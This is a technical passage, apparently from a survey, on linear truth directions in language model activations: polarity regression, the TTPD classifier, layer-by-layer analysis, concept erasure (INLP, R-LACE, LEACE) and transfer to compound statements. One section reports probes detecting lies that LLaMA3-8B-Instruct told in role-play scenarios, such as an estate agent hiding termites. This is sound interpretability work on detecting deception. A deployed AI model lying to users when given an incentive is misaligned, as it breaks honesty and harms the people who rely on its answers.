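- μ_i is the average activation in dataset i. The affirmative and negated statements about a topic count as separate datasets.
- τ_ij is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false.
- p_i is +1 if the dataset is affirmative and −1 if it is negated.
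- t_G and t_P are the unknown vectors, which are the same for every topic.

Four sentences about Paris show what each vector responds to.

| Sentence | Truth, τ (sign along t_G) | Polarity, p | τp (sign along t_P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paris is in Japan. | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Paris is not in Japan. | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The product τp is +1 for both sentences about France and −1 for both about Japan. So t_P tracks whether the city and country match, regardless of the "not". In general, τp is the truth value a statement would have without its "not". This fits Marks and Tegmark's guess that the reversing feature is the association between a city and its country.

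A model can compute the match without processing "not". But truth is the product of match and polarity, each coded as ±1, and no weighted sum of the two separates true sentences from false ones. With weights α and β, the true sentences score α + β and −(α + β), and the false ones score β − α and α − β, so both classes average zero. A direction like t_G can therefore appear only after the model has combined match and polarity in a nonlinear step.

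### What least squares recovers

Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P by ordinary least squares, which minimises the total squared distance between the activations and their predicted values. The predicted effect of truth is t_G + t_P in affirmative datasets and t_G − t_P in negated ones. Neither effect constrains the other, so least squares fits each one to its own group of statements.

If half the statements in every dataset are true, the best fit for a group is half its difference in means. Call this e_A for affirmative statements and e_N for negated ones, each averaged over the topics. Solving t_G + t_P = e_A and t_G − t_P = e_N gives

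t_G = (e_A + e_N)/2

t_P = (e_A − e_N)/2

For example, if e_A is (1, 2) and e_N is (1, −2), then t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2). In the additive model, t_G is the general component g for these two contexts, and t_P is the specific component s.

A pooled difference in means still contains most of s when only a few training statements are negated. The regression estimates e_A and e_N separately, so it removes s whatever the share of negated statements. Having few of them only makes the estimate of e_N noisier. The topics still need equal weight.

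But the half-sum t_G doesn't always point from false to true in both groups. Suppose e_A is (1, 2) but truth has a much weaker effect in negated statements, with e_N equal to (0.3, −0.6). Then t_G is (0.65, 0.7), and its dot product with e_N is −0.225, so it points from true to false for negated statements. This happens whenever the cosine between e_A and e_N is negative and the ratio of the shorter vector's length to the longer's is less than the cosine's absolute value. Vicidomini measured a cosine of −0.415 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so t_G would have failed there if one effect had been less than 41.5% as long as the other. Scaling e_A and e_N to equal length before adding them avoids the problem.

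### Evidence for two dimensions

Bürger and colleagues specified two truth vectors in the regression and used principal component analysis to check whether two are enough. They first centred each dataset on its own mean and averaged its true and false activations separately, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth.

With affirmative statements alone, the first component explained about 60% of the remaining variance, and the others explained much less. If the effects of truth in the six affirmative datasets were equally long and at right angles to one another, each component would explain only 17%. With negated statements included, the first two components together explained more than 60%. Adding conjunctions ("and") and disjunctions ("or") produced no sizeable third component.

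But a share of 60% also leaves room for a large topic-specific part. Suppose that truth has a shared effect of length G in all six topics, plus a separate effect of length S in each, all at right angles. The first component then explains

(6G² + S²) / (6G² + 6S²)

of the variance. This equals 60% when S is about 0.96 times G, so in this simple model each topic's own effect would be almost as long as the shared one.

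The first principal component had a cosine of 0.87 with t_G, and the second had a cosine of 0.93 with t_P. Since PCA doesn't use polarity labels, this shows that the polarity split is also close to the main way truth's effect varies between datasets. These cosines are weaker evidence of agreement than they would be if the vectors could point anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space, because both methods combine the same 12 dataset averages. Two random vectors in a 12-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.3 in absolute value.

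Topic-specific effects of this size would explain why true and false statements about cities remained separable after Bürger and colleagues projected out t_G and t_P. But a new truth direction fitted to the remaining activations for affirmative and negated statements no longer generalised, so the two vectors had contained most of the information about truth that the topics share.

The one exception was training data that included conjunctions, which gave a new direction that again separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions. So these sentences have some truth-related structure outside the plane of t_G and t_P, but it accounts for little of the variance, and t_G separates the true sentences from the false ones without it. Bürger and colleagues don't rule out further directions for other kinds of statement.

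Bürger and colleagues found a similar two-dimensional structure in LLaMA2-13B-chat, Gemma-7B-Instruct and the base version of LLaMA3-8B (before chat training). Their published abstract adds Mistral-7B. They call the structure universal in the sense that it appears across these models. They chose a single layer for each model.

### From a direction to a classifier

To test the vectors as classifiers, Bürger and colleagues estimated them on all topics but one and applied them to the topic left out. As expected, t_G was accurate on both affirmative and negated statements, while t_P was accurate on affirmative statements and almost always wrong on negated ones.

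In this test, they centred each dataset on its own mean and set the threshold at zero. The results therefore show that the directions transfer, but not that one threshold works for every dataset. Someone checking a single chatbot reply could not centre it this way, because they would have no batch of similar replies, half of them true, to average.

Their classifier, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), does without this centring. Its training has four steps:

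1. Estimate t_G by the regression, from equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Use logistic regression to find a polarity direction, q, that points from negated to affirmative statements.
3. Project each activation onto t_G and q, and multiply the projection onto t_G by the square root of the number of tokens in the statement.
4. Fit a second logistic regression to the two resulting numbers, with truth as the label.

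Unlike t_P, the polarity direction q follows p in the table of Paris sentences, so it separates sentences with "not" from those without it, whether they are true or false. TTPD needs q because affirmative and negated statements require slightly different thresholds. In the regression, the dataset means μ_i absorbed this difference.

The scaling in step 3 corrects for statement length. On scientific facts, the squared projection onto t_G fell as statements got longer, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.78 for affirmative statements and −0.96 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues rounded the power to −1, so they multiply the unsquared projection by the square root of the number of tokens. A 40-token statement therefore gets twice the multiplier of a 10-token one.

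They describe this correction as preliminary because the data were noisy and came from a single topic. They guess that the cause is that longer texts activate more concepts while normalisation keeps the activation's total size fixed, so each concept gets a smaller share. Another problem is that their measure, the average squared projection, includes any offset that true and false statements share, so it can fall even if the gap between true and false stays the same.

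For a statement with n tokens, the final score is

α√n (a·t_G) + β(a·q) + γ

The last step fits only α, β and γ. For a fixed length, the result is an ordinary linear probe, so logistic regression on the whole activation could produce the same classifier. But logistic regression fits 4,096 weights, which gives it many more ways to overfit to quirks of the training statements.

TTPD also discards useful information by leaving out t_P. In the earlier example where g has length 1 and s has length 2, a probe along g has an AUROC of 0.92 in both contexts. A method given each statement's polarity could use e_A or e_N as appropriate and reach 0.999. Bürger and colleagues note that using t_P as well would allow much higher accuracy in Gemma-7B if the classifier could estimate polarity reliably.

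Grammatical polarity seems easy to decode. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), which examines multilingual models, reports perfect accuracy for polarity probes in the middle layers. Sentences that have no polarity in the relevant sense are harder to handle. In LLaMA3-8B, true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P. A classifier that treated these sentences as affirmative because they contain no "not" would add a projection onto t_P unrelated to their truth. For this reason, Bürger and colleagues describe the plane using t_G and t_P rather than separate affirmative and negated directions.

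### How TTPD compares with other probes

The table compares TTPD with logistic regression and CCS, all trained on the simple statements. The figures after ± are standard deviations over repeated training on different random samples.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen topics | 93.9 ± 0.3% | 94.5 ± 0.7% | 82.3 ± 5.6% |
| "Larger than" comparisons | 98 ± 1% | 90 ± 15% | not reported |
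| "Smaller than" comparisons | 97 ± 2% | 87 ± 13% | not reported |
| Role-play lies | 95 ± 2% | 79 ± 8% | 73 ± 12% |

TTPD did no better than logistic regression on unseen topics, but it did better on number comparisons and role-play and, by a smaller margin, on conjunctions and disjunctions. Its results also varied much less between training runs.

The role-play test used 26 scenarios that Pacchiardi and colleagues published in 2023, each with one version that gives the model an incentive to lie and one that doesn't. In one scenario, the model plays an estate agent whose buyer asks about pests. The house has termites in one version and no infestation in the other. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct wrote four replies to each of the 52 prompts, and Bürger sorted them by hand. The figures in the table cover only the unambiguous replies, 49 lies and 55 truthful ones.

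These replies differ from the training statements in more than length. The model wrote them itself, and whether the house has termites is a fact about the story in the prompt, so the model can't have learned it during its own training. These differences make it notable that a direction from sentences about cities and chemical symbols worked at all.

A breakdown by type of reply, from a separate set of 10 training runs, suggests why logistic regression did worse.

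| Type of reply | Number | TTPD | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous, truthful | 55 | 99 ± 2% | 91 ± 6% |
| Unambiguous lie | 49 | 90 ± 7% | 57 ± 26% |
| Ambiguous, truthful | 23 | 85 ± 2% | 73 ± 16% |
| Ambiguous lie | 18 | 68 ± 6% | 68 ± 16% |

Logistic regression recognised most truthful replies but missed over 40% of the clear lies, and its accuracy on lies varied greatly between runs. A badly placed threshold would produce this pattern even if the direction were good. TTPD also differs from logistic regression in how it estimates t_G, adjusts the threshold for polarity, and scales for length. Its 16-point lead is good evidence for the whole procedure, but doesn't show how much of the lead comes from separating t_G from t_P.

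TTPD's overall accuracy is about 90% with the ambiguous replies included. Another 63 of the 208 replies matched none of these types, usually because they were too unclear or didn't fit the scenario.

TTPD might also have been detecting the incentive to lie, since the model mostly lied when it had one and told the truth otherwise. Bürger and colleagues checked the cases where the model had an incentive to lie but answered honestly. TTPD classified 90% of these correctly, compared with 77% for CCS and 62% for logistic regression. But there were only six such replies, so each one accounts for about 17 percentage points of accuracy.

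The headline figure for lies also differs between versions of the work. Bürger and colleagues' abstract on the conference website gives 82% for role-play lies, 11 points above an earlier method. The published abstract gives 94%, and their conference slides give 93.8 ± 1.5%.

### Two dimensions, or one stage of processing?

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. In their layer-by-layer results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, t_P dominated at layer 7, t_P and t_G were level at layer 12, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead and t_P was shrinking.

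At layer 12, the two studies agree closely, even though they used different versions of Llama 3. Poulis and colleagues found that t_G and t_P together account for about 66% of truth-related variance, consistent with the figure of more than 60% for the first two principal components. Bürger and colleagues also observed that true and false negated statements did not separate along the affirmative direction at that layer, either correctly or in reverse, as expected when t_G and t_P are equally long and at right angles.

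Bürger and colleagues may have found t_G and t_P about equal because of how they chose their layer. They picked the one with the largest separation between true and false statements within datasets. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the squared separation in any one dataset is proportional to the sum of their squared lengths, so t_P counts toward it in the same way as t_G. The layer with the largest separation can therefore come before the layers where t_G dominates.

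The order in which the vectors appear makes sense because only t_G requires the model to combine the fact with the negation. Poulis and colleagues say that early-layer probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but "match" is more exact. A probe that detected only polarity would perform at chance on negated statements, whereas the early probes trained on affirmative statements ranked negated statements in reverse, with matches above mismatches.

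The directions also change with depth. Poulis and colleagues compared probes for simple facts across layers and found that the early probes pointed in different directions from one another, while the late ones were much more alike. A t_G estimated at layer 12 is therefore a different vector from one estimated at layer 25, so a researcher has to refit it for each layer.

In other models, t_P dominates at greater depth. Vicidomini measured the negative cosine in Qwen2.5-1.5B about halfway through the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) examines two base models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, about two thirds of the way through their layers. It measures separation by d′, the difference between the average scores of true and false statements in standard deviations, which is negative when false statements score higher on average. A probe fitted to simple statements had a d′ of −1.28 on negated statements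 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus.

After supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses, the d′ of such a probe rose to +0.69 in OLMo 2 and +3.05 in Apertus. If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC rose from 0.18 to 0.69 in OLMo 2 and from 0.16 to 0.98 in Apertus. The strength of t_P at a given depth therefore also depends on the model's training. Poulis and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so the sequence of layers they found may not hold for base models.

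In *Represented but misread*, other probes recovered the truth of negated statements from the base models' activations with a perfect AUROC. But the Apertus base model's answers tended to rank false negated statements above true ones (d′ = −0.88), and OLMo 2's answers were only weakly accurate (d′ = +0.80). Apertus's reversed answers would make sense if the model relied on whether the city and country matched, but the study did not test whether individual answers followed the probe's direction.

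So two dimensions describe the middle of the process well, at least for simple facts with and without "not". Before that, truth-related variation lies mostly along the match, and afterwards mostly along truth. In a late layer of an instruction-tuned model, a probe trained on affirmative statements may already work on negated ones. The regression can still check this by measuring how much of the reversing component remains at the chosen layer.

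The regression can only separate context-specific variation from t_G for features that the researcher has labelled. If part of t_G reversed in French sentences, a regression on English statements would leave that part in t_G. Removing it would require French training data and an additional regression term that uses language labels in the same way that the existing term uses polarity labels.

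## Projecting out unwanted directions

The polarity regression separates truth from one labelled feature. A more general approach uses linear algebra to remove an unwanted feature from the activations or from the concept direction. Most of these methods were developed to remove gender or race from representations of text, and truth researchers have borrowed them.

### Subtracting each dataset's mean

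Dataset centring subtracts each dataset's average activation from every activation in that dataset. In the additive model, this removes the context mean m_c, which includes whatever the dataset's examples share, such as topic, format and prompt. It doesn't change the effect of truth, g + s_c, so it can't fix a component that reverses between datasets or a confound that varies within a dataset.

Centring matters most when a researcher pools datasets with different shares of true statements. Suppose that truth has the same effect e in two equally large datasets, A and B, but 90% of the statements in A are true and only 10% of those in B. The pooled difference in means is

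2e + 0.8(m_A − m_B)

and its second term merely tells the datasets apart. After centring, the pooled difference is 0.72e, which points the right way. It is shorter than 2e because the average of an unbalanced dataset contains some of the effect of truth, which centring subtracts too.

Mean subtraction is awkward at test time because a single new input has no dataset mean. Treating the input as a dataset of one would subtract its activation from itself and leave zero. Subtracting the training mean instead leaves an offset of w·(m_new − m_train) in every score.

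He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that regressing activations on an attribute and subtracting the fitted part requires knowing the attribute for every input. Centring has the same limitation because it is the special case where the attribute is the dataset's identity. A researcher can avoid this requirement by projecting out the directions along which the training datasets' means differ, a fixed operation that works on one input at a time without a dataset label. But a new dataset's mean may differ in some other direction, which the projection would not remove.

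### Projecting out a known direction

If a confound lies along a known direction u, a vector of length 1, projection removes it from an activation a:

a − (a·u)u

For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (2, 1), then a·u is 2, and subtracting 2u from a gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a dot product of zero with u.

A researcher can clean either the activations or the probe's direction w, and the scores come out the same:

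w·(a − (a·u)u) = (w − (w·u)u)·a

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used this equivalence to see how removing gender changed a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The words whose weights changed most included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her".

Projecting the unwanted direction u out of a running model's activations changes the input to its later layers, while projecting u out of the concept direction leaves the model unchanged. Fitting a new probe to the projected activations can also give a different result from projecting u out of an existing probe. This can happen with logistic regression, because refitting without u can change the remaining weights. With difference in means, the two results are the same, because the average of the projected activations equals the projection of their average.

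### The cost of overlap

Projecting out u also removes any part of the concept that lies along u. If u has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept vector g, the removed part is 0.6 times as long as g. By Pythagoras, what remains is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8 times as long as g, or 64% of its squared length.

The table shows this for several cosines, along with the AUROC of a probe along what remains of g. The values are calculated assuming that g has length 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

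| Cosine between u and g | Length remaining | Squared length remaining | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 91% | 0.91 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 64% | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.73 |

Projecting out u can still help despite this loss. If a confound unrelated to truth adds a variance of 4 along u, and the cosine between g and u is 0.6, a probe along g has an AUROC of 0.82. Projection raises this to 0.87. Discriminant analysis does slightly better, at 0.88, because it gives u less weight without discarding it. Projection is the safer choice if the confound might become larger or change sign in a new context.

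Overlap also affects how a method divides a direction into shared and specific parts. Karlekar and colleagues split each environment's direction into a part along the shared direction and a residual perpendicular to it, so any overlap with the shared direction counts as shared.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Researchers usually have labels for a confound but don't know its direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues find directions to remove with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

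1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted feature.
2. Project the classifier's weight vector out of every activation.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations.
4. Repeat until no classifier does better than guessing.

The nullspace in the name is the set of vectors that a classifier scores as zero. Each new weight vector is orthogonal to all earlier ones.

"Null It Out" used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove the difference between words with male and female associations from GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier could separate these words perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. The paper's conclusion was that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions.

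*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) disputed this conclusion. It introduced R-LACE, which looks for the projection that makes even the best linear classifier as inaccurate as possible. Removing a single direction was enough for the GloVe vectors and for biographies encoded by BERT, where always guessing the more common gender gives an accuracy of 53.5%.

| Directions removed | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
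|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| 1, by INLP | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| 1, by R-LACE | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| 100, by INLP | 53.2% | 71.9% |

INLP needed about 100 directions to do what R-LACE did with one, and it damaged the information about professions along the way.

Projecting out a classifier's weights leaves behind part of the feature's pattern that the next classifier can use, because the weights are a filter for the feature rather than the pattern itself. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues prove a version of this for linear regression, where INLP first removes the regression weights, although removing the covariance between the activations and the label would be enough.

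One signal can produce several accurate directions. Suppose, for example, that an activation has 111 coordinates, and that a true statement adds 1 to every coordinate while a false one subtracts 1. Each coordinate also has independent noise, with a variance of 1 in one coordinate, 10 in ten others, and 100 in the remaining hundred. The table shows what INLP finds when each round uses discriminant analysis with unlimited data.

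| Round | AUROC of the new direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.97 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.89 | 81% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 50% |

The three directions are orthogonal and accurate, but the activations contain only one truth signal, which moves all the coordinates together. Each classifier relies most on the least noisy coordinates still available, so later classifiers can detect the same signal in the remaining coordinates. Projecting out the difference in means, which has the same value in every coordinate, would remove the signal in one step.

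Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) propose that one-step method, which they call Mean Projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. On the GloVe vectors, one projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP also improved the match between word vectors and human judgements of word similarity, which had looked like a benefit of the method. But removing random directions after Mean Projection produced the same improvement, so INLP's later rounds seem to act much like random projections.

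Removing many directions also damages other concepts. In BERT, 20 rounds of INLP for parts of speech removed 360 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by guessing the most common one. Projecting out 360 random directions would remove, on average, 47% of the squared length of any other concept vector.

### LEACE

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) report the BERT result and offer an alternative, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), that removed only 17 dimensions for the 18 parts of speech. LEACE makes the average activations of all the classes equal, which prevents any linear probe from doing better than a constant prediction. Belrose and colleagues prove that this guarantee requires equal averages, and that LEACE achieves them with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations.

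It has three steps:

1. Rescale the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated, which is called whitening.
2. Project out the difference between the class averages.
3. Undo the rescaling.

For a label with two values, these steps reduce to

a − [f·(a − μ) / (f·δ)] δ

where μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the class averages, and f = Σ_h⁻¹δ, with Σ_h the covariance of all the data. LEACE thus measures the unwanted feature with its filter, f, and subtracts it along its pattern, δ. Mean Projection uses δ for both.

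In the earlier example with two-number activations, truth moves the activation along (1, 0), and an unrelated feature such as formality moves it along (1, 1). Formality varies continuously, so its covariance with each coordinate replaces δ, which again gives (1, 1). Orthogonal projection and LEACE both remove the effect of formality completely, but orthogonal projection changes the effect of truth from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), while LEACE only changes it to (0.92, −0.08).

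The smaller change matters when later layers, or a probe fitted earlier, must use the edited activations, but it doesn't give a new probe any extra information. After either method, only the difference between the two coordinates remains, and the AUROC of a difference-in-means probe rises from 0.91 to 0.999. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) also found very similar results with LEACE and Mean Projection, and recommends trying Mean Projection first because it is faster. In two of that study's three tests, removing random directions disrupted the model's main task more than INLP did, so the disruption under INLP couldn't be attributed to the erased feature.

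The guarantee covers only linear readout, because classes with equal averages can still differ in other ways, such as their spread. After the 35 rounds of INLP on GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a classifier, presumably nonlinear, predicted an erased attribute with 84.5% accuracy after LEACE, down only from 88.0%. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so they may still be able to use a feature that no linear probe can find. LEACE also guarantees equal class averages only on the data used to fit it.

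### When the confound correlates with truth

Erasure becomes harder when the unwanted feature correlates with the concept, which is when researchers need it most. Suppose that 75% of true statements are formal and 75% of false ones are informal. In the two-number example, with formality now coded as +1 or −1, the difference between the averages of formal and informal statements is

2(1, 1) + (1, 0) = (3, 2)

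The first term is the effect of formality. The second is an effect of truth, which appears because formal statements are more often true. Projecting out (3, 2) therefore removes some of the effect of truth as well.

It also fails to remove formality. Apart from noise, the only remaining information is 2y − z, where y is truth and z is formality. This quantity averages zero for both formal and informal statements, as LEACE guarantees. But among true statements, it is 1 for formal ones and 3 for informal ones, so a linear probe can still tell them apart.

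He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If two binary labels are associated and any linear signal for the wanted one remains, the unwanted one must stay linearly readable either in the data as a whole or within at least one class of the wanted label. They found such leftover information after applying LEACE in all four vision models they tested on images of faces.

They fix this by removing the differences found within each class. In the example, the difference between formal and informal statements is (2, 2) among both the true and the false statements, so projecting out (1, 1) removes only formality. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues had used a similar refinement in INLP, training each classifier on the biographies of a single profession. Neither method can be applied if every true statement is formal and every false one informal, because then neither class contains both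 kinds of statement to compare.

A probe for the confound can also respond to other features even without such a correlation. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) designed a setup to favour learning only the concept's own features, but the probe still gave weight to others. Projecting out the probe's direction would remove part of those other features too.

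### Stratified projection

Ying and colleagues kept the directions that INLP finds and normally discards, and used them to show that Llama-3.3-70B has truth directions that vary in generality. Their ten domains were five kinds of truth, two kinds of lie, and three existing tests of honesty covering insider trading, role-play and deliberate underperformance.

Their method, Stratified INLP, works from general to specific. It projects out every direction it has found before looking for the next:

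1. Train on all domains together and extract five directions.
2. Train on fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements and extract three more.
3. Train on definitional, empirical and fictional statements and extract six more.
4. Train on each domain separately and extract four directions for each.

The first general direction, which comes from the joint training described earlier, had an accuracy of at least 0.85 in every domain. The other four were also accurate in every domain. Most of the domain-specific directions were accurate in their own domain but close to chance (0.5) in the others. These accuracies measure how well the directions classify, not whether they steer the model.

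The reported counts of shared directions are inconsistent. The steps above follow the main text and give 14. The appendix lists five for all domains, three for the honesty tests, four for the four kinds of statement and ten for the last group, which makes 22, but elsewhere it gives the total as 21.

### Selective erasure

Ying and colleagues used LEACE to look for directions that some domains share and others don't. They erased one kind of truth, such as fictional truth, from all the activations, then retrained a probe on each domain and tested it on every domain.

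Probes trained and tested on the erased kind of truth fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. Probes for the other domains still worked almost perfectly on their own data, so they hadn't needed the erased direction. Transfer between these other domains still worked well for some pairs but failed completely for others, and which pairs failed depended on the kind of truth erased.

To explain this pattern, Ying and colleagues assigned a subspace to every possible group of domains and gave each subspace a capacity of zero or more. In this model, a probe can transfer between two domains through any subspace they share, and erasing a domain deletes every subspace it uses. They looked for the fewest nonzero capacities that could reproduce the measured AUROCs. The largest capacities went to subspaces shared by three to six domains, rather than to the one shared by all domains or those used by only one.

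This fit shows that the domains overlap unevenly, but uneven overlap doesn't require a separate subspace for each group. Suppose that the effects of four kinds of truth are equally long and lie in one plane:

| Kind of truth | Angle | Component left after erasing fictional truth |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional | 0° | 0 |
| Definitional | 20° | 0.34 |
| Logical | 30° | 0.50 |
| Ethical | −30° | −0.50 |

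Before erasure, a difference-in-means probe for any of the four types of truth ranks true statements above false ones in the other three, because every pair of effects is less than 90° apart. Erasing the fictional truth direction leaves only the vertical component of each effect. The probes for definitional and logical truth still transfer to each other, but both now rank false ethical statements above true ones. Erasure can therefore cause selective failure in just two dimensions, even when no direction belongs to a particular group. Ying and colleagues' model can't represent this reversal, because its capacities can only add to transfer.

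The way they produced false statements may also have created some of the overlap. For four of the five kinds of truth, they had another language model turn true statements into false ones, sometimes by adding "not", as in "Peter Pan cannot fly". They also had it change statements in several other ways to limit such cues, but "not" is probably still more common in the false statements. A direction that works for those four kinds of truth could therefore partly detect negation.

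### Whether several directions mean several representations

The example with 111 coordinates shows why the five general directions don't imply five representations of truth. If some coordinates are noisier than others, as in any real model, INLP can find several accurate orthogonal directions for one signal, so it is a poor way to count signals. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not ideal for erasure and say they chose it because it produces several accurate, orthogonal directions.

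The theorem behind LEACE implies that ten domains require projecting out at most ten directions, because each domain has one difference between its true and false averages. Removing all ten would make the two averages equal in every domain, so a linear probe would find no information about truth in the data used to compute them. According to the main text, Stratified INLP extracted 14 shared directions and four for each domain, or 54 if all ten domains are included. Most of these directions must capture the same differences again.

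The opposite mistake is to conclude that a concept is one-dimensional because removing one direction erases it. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent whether a supplied answer to a question is correct. In the five models they tested it on, removing one direction with R-LACE lowered the AUROC to between 0.48 and 0.51, which is about chance. They point out that this would happen however many dimensions the model used, as with the hallucination probes discussed earlier. The gradual decline over many rounds of INLP doesn't establish the number of dimensions either, because a one-dimensional mechanism could also produce it.

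Cho and colleagues instead estimated the number of dimensions with an intervention. They trained a small subspace so that swapping the activations' components in that subspace between a correct and an incorrect answer would reverse the predicted correctness. Subspaces of one to five dimensions worked best, depending on the model. The researchers tested this at only one layer of each of five models, and only on data like the training data, so the result doesn't show how many dimensions different domains share.

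The domain-specific directions are better evidence of real differences. If truth had the same effect and the noise were the same in every domain, a direction that was accurate in one domain would be accurate in all of them. Near-chance accuracy elsewhere therefore means that something related to the label differs between domains. The difference could be in how the model represents truth, or it could be a quirk of how the true and false examples in that domain were written. Projection can't distinguish these explanations, because a quirk that matches the truth labels in one dataset looks like a truth direction specific to that dataset.

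## Transfer to conjunctions, questions and longer texts

Most of the truth directions described so far come from single short sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France." Ordinary text also contains questions, sentences that join several claims, and claims surrounded by other material. Researchers have therefore tested whether these directions still separate true from false in such text.

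### Joining two statements

Bürger and colleagues made conjunctions by joining two statements on the same topic with "and". They chose the parts independently and gave each a 71% (1/√2) chance of being true, so both parts are true in half of the conjunctions. Most of their disjunctions give one subject two possible endings, at most one of which is correct, for example that Malacca is in either Malaysia or Vietnam.

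TTPD, the classifier based on t_G and polarity, was trained only on simple affirmative and negated statements. Its average accuracy on the compound sentences was 75.1%, compared with 70.2% for logistic regression and 69.7% for CCS. On simple statements about unseen topics, TTPD and logistic regression both reached about 94%.

A probe that responded only to the last part of each sentence would do about as well as TTPD. It would correctly classify every true conjunction and the 59% of false ones whose last part is false, for an accuracy of 79%. On the disjunctions with two endings, it would score 75%. So an accuracy of 75.1% doesn't show that a classifier detects the truth of the whole sentence.

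But low accuracy can also hide an almost perfect direction. Suppose that a probe's scores average 2 for true statements and −2 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 0. A new sentence form might raise every score by the same amount:

| Rise in every score | AUROC | Accuracy | Share labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 98% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.998 | 92% | 58% |
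| 2 | 0.998 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 0.998 | 58% | 92% |

Accuracy falls almost to chance while the AUROC stays the same. Bürger and colleagues say that different types of statement need different thresholds. They also found that adding compound sentences to the training data only marginally improved the separation of such sentences. A direction fitted to simple statements was therefore about as good as one fitted to compound sentences, which suggests that the threshold caused much of the loss in accuracy.

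A perfect AUROC on each type of sentence wouldn't show that the model represents the meanings of "and" and "or". Suppose a probe's score counted the true parts. True conjunctions would score 2 and false ones 0 or 1, while true disjunctions would score 1 and false ones 0. The AUROC would be 1 for each type, but no single threshold would work for both, because a sentence scoring 1 would be true if it were a disjunction and false if it were a conjunction. Pooling the two types is a stricter test. On an equal mixture, the counting probe's AUROC would be only 0.90.

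Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements and tested them on compound ones, using Llama-3.1-8B. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both conjunctions and disjunctions. The probes did notably better on conjunctions for three of the six topics: animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues rewrote the disjunctions to repeat the subject in full, as the conjunctions do, so pronouns don't explain the difference.

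Bürger and colleagues suggest that true and false disjunctions are harder to separate than true and false conjunctions because "or" is harder for the model to interpret. The way they built the sentences may also contribute. True conjunctions have on average 1.17 more true parts than false conjunctions, while true disjunctions have on average only one more than false disjunctions. A probe whose output partly depends on the number of true parts would therefore separate the conjunctions more easily.

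### Counting and arithmetic

Poulis and colleagues moved from two statements to a series of tasks that need more and more steps. The table gives an example of each task. Its last column shows how much of the variance in activations at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lies along the direction of a probe trained on that task.

| Task | Example of a true statement | Variance along the probe's direction |
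|---|---|---|
| One fact | Paris is in France. | 17.0% |
| One negated fact | Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6% |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Rome is in Italy. | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Lyon. | 3.3% |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain: Madrid, Rome, Seville, Cairo, Lima. | 1.1% |
| Two counts, six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Spain and 1 in Italy: Madrid, Rome, Seville, Cairo, Lima, Oslo. | 1.1% |
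| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5% |

A probe trained on single facts transferred well to negated facts and conjunctions, but much less well to counting over five or six cities. A probe trained on the harder task of counting over two cities still had an AUROC of only 0.57 on five-city counting, while a probe trained on five-city counting reached 0.82 on held-out examples.

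Even a probe trained on labels from the five-city task reaches only 0.82, which shows that truth is harder to read linearly in that task. The further drop to 0.57 for the transferred probe is a failure of transfer. If each probe's scores are normally distributed, the transferred probe separates true from false by only about a fifth as many standard deviations as the task's own probe.

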